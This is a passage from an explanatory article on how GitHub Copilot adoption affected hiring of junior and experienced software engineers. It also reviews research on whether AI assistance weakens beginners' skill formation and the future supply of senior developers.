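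In any given month before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. The rate did not rise as the review approached, so firms were not preparing purchases for it. Six months after their review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and after a year the gap was about 20 points. The gap opened gradually because firms still had to evaluate the product, approve it and set it up after the review.

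Firms reviewed early and firms reviewed late had similar hiring rates, shares of juniors and growth before the launch. But firms reviewed in the first half of 2023 were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had traditionally dealt with the biggest accounts early in the year. The results barely change when Raymond and Dillon compare firms of similar size or in similar industries.

### From 55 hires to 39

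Before Copilot, the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter, including software engineers, testers, and people who run or protect networks. A year after the review, hiring was an estimated 7% lower than at firms still waiting for one, which would reduce that average to about 51. This is the effect of reaching a review, and it understates the effect of Copilot because the review did not change what most firms did about Copilot. Some would have bought it anyway, and others still had not bought it a year later.

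Raymond and Dillon estimate the effect of Copilot itself by attributing the whole fall in hiring to the firms whose decision the review changed. Of every 1,000 firms that reach a review, 215 have Copilot four quarters later only because of the review. By then, the 1,000 firms together are hiring 3,900 fewer people a quarter, an average of 3.9 each. If the review hasn't changed hiring at the other 785 firms, the 215 must account for the whole fall, which is about 18 fewer hires each per quarter. That would take them from 55 hires a quarter to about 37.

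Raymond and Dillon do the same division with proportional changes, which they measure in logarithms:

effect of Copilot on hiring = effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34

A change of −0.34 in the logarithm is a fall of 29%, which takes the firms from 55 hires a quarter to 39.

| Group of firms | Technical hires per quarter before | A year after the review | Change |
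|---|---|---|---|
| All firms that reached a review | 55 | 51 | −7% |
| Firms that bought Copilot because of the review | 55 | 39 | −29% |

The division also magnifies any error. The plausible range for the second group runs from a 61% fall in hiring to a 9% rise, so the data do not firmly rule out no change. The evidence that reviews lowered hiring is somewhat better. In the monthly figures, technical hiring was a statistically significant 7.6% lower after a year. Hiring at these firms probably fell, but 29% is only a rough estimate of the decline.

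The estimate also applies only to firms that the review persuaded. Companies that bought Copilot before any review, or still had no interest after theirs, might have reacted differently.

### Whether the reviews lowered hiring in some other way

The calculation assumes that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. But a review might fall when a firm sets its budget, in which case hiring could drop after every review. To test this, Raymond and Dillon moved each firm's review date back a year, before the enterprise version of Copilot existed, and found no significant effect on hiring.

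This test is not very conclusive, because it can follow firms for only two quarters before Copilot came out, and the real fall in hiring emerged mainly in the third and fourth quarters. Technical hiring was about 3% lower two quarters after the substitute dates, compared with about 5% lower two quarters after the real ones. Neither figure is statistically significant, and they are too close together to tell apart. The result is more reassuring for junior software engineers, for whom the estimate for the substitute dates is almost exactly zero.

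A second test uses accountants, whom nearly all the firms employ and whose work is also exposed to AI. If a review had coincided with a general hiring freeze, or with the purchase of AI tools for the whole office, the firms should have hired fewer accountants too. They hired slightly more, though the difference could be chance. Hiring of engineers who maintain systems and infrastructure, and whose jobs involve less coding, did not fall either, as it would have in a freeze across the whole technology department.

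### The juniors who wrote code

Earlier experiments found that Copilot sped up the least experienced developers the most, but hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that bought Copilot because of a review. The range is again wide, from a 72% fall to a 1% rise.

The comparison between kinds of jobs is much more precise. Raymond and Dillon split eight technical roles into two halves by how much coding they involve. The upper half was software engineers, application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers, and the lower half was infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers. Junior hiring fell in all four of the upper roles and rose in all four of the lower ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

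| Hires at firms that bought Copilot | Before | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of technical juniors hired into coding-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
| Juniors' share of hires in coding-heavy roles | 57% | 45% |
| Juniors' share of hires in other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

This comparison is between jobs at the same firms, so a shock that affected all of a firm's hiring cannot explain the difference between them. Neither the amount of coding in a role nor being junior predicted the fall by itself. The combination of the two did, and a single exposure score for each occupation would miss it.

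Raymond and Dillon's explanation is that a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can describe a small function, assign it and check the result, whereas an experienced engineer's coding is tied to design decisions and responsibility to other teams. Experienced engineers may also have used Copilot to do work that juniors once did for them. The data cannot show whether firms were responding to time Copilot had already saved or to time managers expected it to save.

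Hiring of experienced software engineers fell less, by an estimated 15%, but the range around that estimate includes both a halving and a large rise. The estimate therefore does not show that experienced hiring was unaffected, and the conclusion that Copilot had no effect on it depends mostly on the comparison across roles.

### Fewer recruits, no more departures

There was no clear rise in dismissals or other departures. A year after a review, departures of technical staff were about 3% higher than at firms still waiting for one. That difference is well within the range of chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Job postings fell by about 14% four quarters after a review, though this estimate is only borderline significant. Vacancies stayed open no longer than before, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them.

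The fall in hiring would have been hard to notice inside the firms. The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, which is about 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon directly estimate that technical headcount fell by 1.6%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The reduction matters much more to graduates, who need one of those 18 openings.

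The firms did not appear to move the work abroad. About four fifths of them had staff in India, where many multinationals employ engineers at lower cost. Copilot might have made offshore teams more attractive by helping them understand unfamiliar code, or it might have automated the well-defined tasks that firms tend to send there. Technical hiring after a review fell by about 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries. The estimates are too imprecise to show a difference, so they do not rule out a shift to India.

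### Who still got hired

The share of postgraduate degree holders among the juniors whom firms did hire did not change detectably, nor did their years since graduation. Newly hired experienced software engineers were on average 1.3 years further past graduation, and the share of them with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number they moved into such jobs from within did not fall.

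The 1.3-year estimate is probably too high. It is an average over all the firms that reached a review, but only about a fifth of them bought Copilot as a result. If the whole change came from those firms, as assumed in the hiring calculation, their new experienced engineers would have six or seven more years of experience than before, on top of an average of 8.7, which is hard to believe. The graduation date is also missing for about half of the jobs in the data. Firms may well have become choosier about experienced engineers, but by less than estimated.

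The average experience that developer postings ask for may have risen because firms advertised fewer beginner jobs and asked for more from experienced candidates. This would fit the fall in junior hiring and the rise in experienced hires' qualifications. If employers had raised the standard for beginners, the juniors they hired should have had better degrees or more experience, but they did not.

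But employers could also have become more demanding in ways that a profile doesn't record. A profile shows a graduate's degree and graduation year, but not whether they can direct a coding agent and explain its output. The two sources also cover different employers. The postings come from the whole US market, and the hires come from large multinationals that use GitHub.

### How much of the slump Copilot explains

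Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. These are averages for all the firms, and their close match to the estimates for firms that bought Copilot because of a review is a coincidence. Hiring began to drop in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's enterprise release, and firms that never bought it also cut their hiring sharply, so much of the fall would have happened without Copilot.

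Raymond and Dillon calculate Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's hiring changed by the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot changed hiring only at firms that bought it because of a review | 3 | 19% |
| Copilot changed hiring by the same proportion at every firm that bought it | 8.1 | 51% |

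Other causes account for about half of the fall even under the last assumption, and for over 80% under the first two. The study cannot separate those causes, which may include interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and the tax rule on software salaries. The 51% is not a strict maximum, as Raymond and Dillon acknowledge, because firms that bought Copilot early may have cut hiring by more than the firms they could measure. All three shares are also uncertain because the estimates behind them are.

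The calculation covers all technical workers. Openings for juniors in coding-heavy roles fell by a larger proportion than openings for other technical workers, so Copilot could account for a larger share of the juniors' decline, but Raymond and Dillon don't estimate that share.

### What the GitHub study leaves out

The firms are mostly old and large, averaging 47 years in age and over 8,000 employees. Startups might respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring more developers. The results cover only the first year after a review and predate the enterprise versions of coding agents. Those agents could reduce junior hiring further, as they may have done at Anthropic, or extend the effect to experienced developers.

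The comparison group also shrinks over time. Almost every firm had a review within about a year of the launch, so by the fourth quarter only firms with unusually late reviews remained for comparison. Most of the study's conclusions depend on the estimates for that quarter, and the small comparison group is one reason those estimates have wide ranges.

The employment figures come from online profiles collected by Revelio, which people update late or not at all, although Revelio corrects for the delay. For the roughly one-fifth of firms that publish their headcount in US regulatory filings, yearly changes in the Revelio figures agree fairly well with changes in the filings, with a correlation of 0.58. Late or missing updates probably add noise, and would bias the result only if people at firms with early reviews updated their profiles differently from people at firms with late ones.

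Dillon's employer, Microsoft, sells Copilot, but it is unclear which result would benefit the company. Evidence that Copilot lets customers hire fewer people might help sell it, but it is also awkward publicity. Outsiders cannot fully check the analysis because the purchase and contract records are private, but the study required them.

### Why the results can all be right

The studies measure different things. Hosseini and Lichtinger, like Raymond and Dillon, found losses among juniors and little or no harm to seniors, while Yotzov and colleagues asked about total employment. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review made 16 fewer technical hires a quarter, which is about 0.2% of the average firm's workforce. An executive who reports no effect on employment could therefore be right for practical purposes even if the company is hiring far fewer junior programmers.

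The tools also differed. Copilot helps with a large part of junior programmers' work, whereas a chatbot that saves an office worker 3% of the day does not replace anyone. Danish workplaces could therefore have absorbed chatbots by reorganising tasks, as Humlum and Vestergaard conclude, while large software employers cut a particular kind of hire. Raymond and Dillon's first two calculations, which attribute 10% and 19% of the slump in technical hiring to Copilot, are also compatible with the Danish upper limit of nearly a quarter of the fall in early-career workers' share.

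Comparing firms can also give a different result from counting jobs across the whole economy. Suppose two firms each hire 50 juniors a year. One adopts an AI tool and cuts its hiring to 30, and the other hires ten of the juniors the first would have hired, bringing its total to 60. The adopter now hires 50% fewer juniors than its rival, but the two firms' combined hiring has fallen by 10%, from 100 to 90.

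Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also understate AI's effect on hiring. Suppose two firms expect AI to do much of a junior's work and each cuts its hiring from 50 to 40, but only one buys the tool. A comparison between them would find no effect, although graduates have lost a fifth of their openings. An advance hiring freeze would look like this in the Danish data. Anticipation would also explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters cut hiring before most of them had advertised for an AI specialist. Neither study can test whether this happened, because that requires knowing how many juniors employers would have hired if nobody had expected anything of AI.

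National figures include the effects of AI on every firm, but also everything else that happened in the same years, and they differ between countries. Tucker found that early-career hiring in the United States fell in the industries and states most exposed to AI. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (2026), which uses records of all private-sector employment in Norway, reports almost no gap there, with employment growing by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. If expectations about AI alone were enough to stop firms hiring, Norwegian employers should have cut hiring too, unless something in their labour market protected young workers.

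## How beginners learn the work, and where senior developers will come from

If firms hire fewer juniors now, they may run short of senior developers later. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Developers acquire senior skill by doing junior work under supervision.
2. AI is taking over that work.
3. Firms will not pay to train beginners whose work they no longer need, because rivals can hire them away once they are trained.
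4. Senior developers will therefore become scarce.

There is good evidence that AI is taking over junior work, since agents now do much of it and firms that bought Copilot hired fewer juniors into coding-heavy jobs. The claims about learning and the cost of training are harder to establish. The conclusion also depends on how much senior skill firms will need in ten years.

### Learning a new library

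In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

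The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or 15 percentage points, but either gap is large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Scores differed most on the debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. People also need debugging skills to check an agent's code.

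Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
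| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. People who asked the AI only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who handed it everything. But the participants chose their own approach, and the keener or more able ones may have been more likely to ask questions. The experiment shows that access to AI lowered scores on average, but it doesn't show that telling a junior to ask for explanations would prevent the loss.

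InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who objected that the experiment measures how people learn something new to them, not how AI affects programmers in general. That is true, but juniors spend much of their time learning new things. Other limits matter more. Only four of the 52 participants had three years or less of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which encouraged shortcuts. The quiz came straight after the tasks, whereas a junior at work would probably use the library again the next week.

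### Building with an agent

A chat assistant needs a question for each answer, but an agent can do a whole task from one instruction. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. They all then answered questions about their own code and extended the game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button.

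The agent users built the first version faster and more accurately but understood it much less. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as experienced students' code, so a manager who looked only at the finished game could not have told the two groups apart, but the novices scored lower on the questions. Students who pasted in the task description and accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

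Students who used the agent extended their games slightly more accurately than the others, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who used the agent did worse. Agent users still preferred the agent, although they reported understanding less.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar split. Students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, compared with 0.69 for students without it, and took an average of 16 minutes instead of 24. Afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The AI users also did worse on the quiz both times, which matters more than forgetting exact lines.

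These experiments lasted an hour or two, and evidence from whole courses is less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of 1,069 people learning to program. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between those who learned with AI and those who learned without it. Those who learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when the exam allowed AI, and about the same as other students when it didn't. Exams that allow AI are closer to a junior's job, where AI is normally available. But somebody also has to notice when the AI is wrong, and exams without AI test that better. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and all of them appeared before 2026.

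### AI as a tutor

Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people studied under supervision. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found the opposite effect overall. People did better with help but then worse without it, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

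Generative AI can help people learn practical skills too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a trial with 187 dental students in Wuhan. Those who trained for a week with videos and ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided skills test than those who had only the videos.

The results are more consistent when a teacher decides how the AI should behave. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), such tools raised scores, mostly on supervised paper exams, by 0.32 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 63rd. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people gained 0.56 standard deviations more from an AI system built for learning than from a plain assistant. The system's advantage over a language model set up as a teacher was smaller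 and could be due to chance.

AI can teach juniors some of what seniors used to teach, especially textbook knowledge. It cannot teach a junior at an online shop that the warehouse's label printer cuts off long street names unless somebody has written that down. A junior with a deadline also has less reason than a student to ask AI for explanations, because handing it the task is quicker.

### The path to seniority in South Korea

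Yu and Moon looked at how people learn from their seniors. They interviewed six senior engineers and eight computing and electronics students or recent graduates who were about to start work. South Korea is an early case because 51.8% of its workers use generative AI at work, almost double the American share. Its leading technology companies used to recruit graduates in cohorts but have largely stopped, and now hire experienced people as they need them. IT job postings fell 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of postings were for entry-level jobs.

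These recruitment figures come from a newspaper report and predate today's coding agents. The Bank of Korea also argues that the country's labour market shifts the burden of adjustment from existing employees to newcomers. The figures show how hard it has become to enter the trade in South Korea, but not how much of the change is due to AI.

Yu and Moon start from the premise that senior developers now give entry-level tasks to AI. One startup founder let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He had learned the trade himself by doing the same menial work. Yu and Moon identify three consequences from the interviews.

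The first is that beginners make fewer mistakes of their own. One senior developer said that people become senior by learning how work should not be done. A student said they had seen only good examples and so didn't know what bad ones looked like.

The second is pressure from classmates. One student did his assignments himself until everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores, and then he felt he had to use it too. He earned the same grade in two related courses, but thought he had learned much more in one, while the other had mostly made him better at using ChatGPT. Among the working programmers in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

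The third is that seniors underestimate the problem. One senior wanted to hire people with hands-on experience and believed juniors could fill gaps in their knowledge with AI, but he also said firms could no longer wait for juniors to gain that experience. The founder thought his own generation could judge AI's output because of its long experience, but that the next generation could not. He asked who would become the next senior and said nobody had a solution.

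The link between mistakes and learning is the best supported of the three because it fits Shen and Tamkin's results. But the eight students had not started work, so their accounts are about classrooms. The evidence about workplaces comes from six seniors, one of whom said that juniors' work had hardly changed. Yu and Moon did not measure anyone's skill, and they say that 14 interviews cannot show how common these patterns are.

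### Who pays for training

Suppose the online shop pays a junior $60,000 in the first year, spends $30,000 of its seniors' time on teaching them, and gets $70,000 worth of routine work in return. It loses $20,000 that year. If the developer brings in $30,000 more than their pay in each later year, the shop is ahead before the end of the second. But if a rival hires the developer after the first year, the shop doesn't recover its loss, and the rival can afford to offer more pay because it spent nothing on training.

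A firm that pays for training does not receive all the benefit, because other employers can hire away the people it trains. It therefore trains fewer people than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Economists call this a training externality. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites evidence that engineers who wrote better code after sitting near their teammates were also more likely to be hired away.

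Rivals could always hire away trained juniors, but firms trained them anyway because the juniors' routine work covered most of the cost. If an AI agent can do the same work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the shop, and the first year costs the shop $80,000. The developer then has to stay nearly three more years for the shop to break even. If AI also answers enough of the junior's questions to cut the teaching cost to $10,000, the first year costs $60,000 and the shop breaks even after two more years.

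A junior could in principle pay for the training by accepting a lower salary. In the $80,000 case, however, the shop would lose $20,000 even if the junior worked for free.

### A model of knowledge passed between generations

Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, builds a model of the whole economy around this problem. Its main assumptions are:

- People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill.
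- Each expert runs one project, which has a fixed number of routine tasks. Machines do some of them and novices do the rest.
- A novice learns by working beside an expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.
- Novices have no savings, cannot borrow against future earnings and cannot earn less than nothing, so they can pay for training only with their work.

Suppose each project needs one expert and three novices, and there are as many novices as experts. The most skilled third of experts then employ all the novices, and the next generation learns only from them. If a machine takes over one novice's tasks on each project, each expert hires two novices, and the top half of experts employ them all. No novice has lost a job, but some now learn from weaker experts who previously taught nobody. Those novices become less skilled experts and pass less on to the generation after them.

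Since growth in the model comes from spreading the best experts' skills, it depends on *n*, the number of novices per expert:

growth factor per period = *n*^θ

Here θ measures how far the very best experts are ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, going from three novices to two cuts the growth factor from 1.73 to 1.41. Automation still raises output at first, by 68% in Ide's own illustration, because machines do the tasks better. But that gain shrinks every period and is gone after three, and from then on output stays lower than it would have been without automation.

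The main estimate comes from the 2025 version of the model, which differs in some details. If AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth in US output per person falls by 0.05 percentage points, from a baseline of 2%. If it automates 30%, growth falls by 0.35 points. In that case, a one-off gain of 7% from adopting AI disappears within 20 years, and output is 14% lower by 2100 than without AI.

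Ide calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out new ideas that AI might help people find. It also assumes that 65% of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, the kind people learn through practice. In Ide's formula, the effect depends on roughly the square of that share, so halving the share would cut the effect from 0.35 points to about 0.08. The 2026 revision gives no growth estimate in its main text.

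The slowdown in growth depends on the assumption that an expert can run only one project. If machines free enough of an expert's time for two projects with two novices each, the expert hires four novices instead of three, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the evidence so far points to fewer juniors, and cites the payroll study and the work of Hosseini and Lichtinger. He acknowledges that this evidence doesn't show where the displaced juniors went or who teaches them now.

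Firms automate too much because novices can pay only a limited amount for training. If novices could borrow, they would pay the best experts to train them, and those experts would automate only when the gain exceeded the value of the teaching. Software firms pay their juniors, but the effect is similar because a graduate with rent to pay can't accept much less than a living wage.

### Starting at a smaller firm

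Computing graduates who now start at smaller businesses are still learning on the job, and the ADP payroll sample may miss some of them. The supply of future senior developers may therefore be shrinking less than the figures suggest.

In Ide's model, however, what matters is whom a graduate learns from. He cites research showing that economists who looked for their first job in a weak year for hiring got lower-ranked posts and published less for years afterwards. In Spain, people whose first employer was larger later earned more, partly because they seem to have learned more at that firm. Neither finding concerns software, and a startup run by excellent engineers may teach a graduate more than a large company would. The risk is greater for a graduate who is a small firm's only developer, because nobody else there can review their code.

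### Whether firms will still need senior skill

A shortage of seniors would develop slowly. If developers work for 30 years after their junior period, and firms hire a fifth fewer juniors for ten years, then ten of the 30 yearly intakes would be a fifth smaller, leaving about 7% fewer seniors. In that time, agents may learn to do much of what seniors do now. They improved quickly in 2026 even on the open-ended tasks that Anthropic's engineers gave them. One of the Korean seniors expected people who had built things with AI since childhood to start work at a senior level.

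But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who already knew more about programming understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. Ide argues that even if AI makes today's expertise obsolete, people would still need judgment to tell when its output is reliable. The worry about a shortage of senior developers therefore depends on whether firms will still rely on people to check AI's work in the mid-2030s, when today's missing juniors would have become senior. If they do, they will not be able to fix a shortage quickly, because a junior hired in 2035 would take years to become senior.

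### What employers have promised and done

IBM announced in 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. This is evidence that a large technology company sees a reason to hire beginners, but the size of the increase is unclear without the starting number. A firm that cut its intake from 300 to 100 and then tripled it would be back where it began. Entry-level hires may also work in sales or support. A better measure is how many junior developers started, how many stayed and how many became senior, though the last won't be known for several years. The same applies to apprenticeships and to graduate schemes built around AI tools.

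One of Yu and Moon's interviewees described how their team already trains newcomers. The newcomer first corrects a missing full stop and takes the change through the release process. The team then assigns larger tasks without explaining how to solve them, so the newcomer has to define the problem and find the right seniors to consult. Finally, the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and try to solve it. This preserves practice that an agent could easily take over, but the evidence is one engineer's description of one team, with no data on how the newcomers fared.

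Yu and Moon also point to industries where rules or official advice protect practice. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and nuclear plant operators must train regularly in simulators. Those measures maintain the skills of people who already have jobs, but software firms would first have to hire the beginners. Ide suggests subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors, support for apprenticeships, and taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work. He would use them only where there is evidence that a tool's harm to learning outweighs its benefits.

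### Fewer students

Students are already responding to the job market. Business Standard reported that US undergraduate computing enrolment fell 12% in autumn 2026, and the National Student Clearinghouse data behind that figure show an 18% fall over two years. Graduate enrolment fell 27% over the same two years.

Future graduating classes could shrink by more than 18%. In a four-year programme with 100 students in each year, an 18% fall would cut total enrolment from 400 to 328. If the whole fall came from the two newest classes, they would have 128 students between them instead of 200, a fall of 36%. Some older students have probably switched subjects, so the true fall in those two classes is likely to be smaller.

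Smaller graduating classes would make it easier for each graduate to find a junior job. If 100 graduates compete for 70 jobs, 30 don't get one, but if only 82 compete, 12 don't. Firms train 70 people either way, so the number of future seniors stays the same. Falling enrolment would reduce the supply of seniors only if junior hiring recovered to more than 82 jobs. Most students who started in 2026 will graduate in 2030, so employers that decide to hire more beginners around then could find too few of them.
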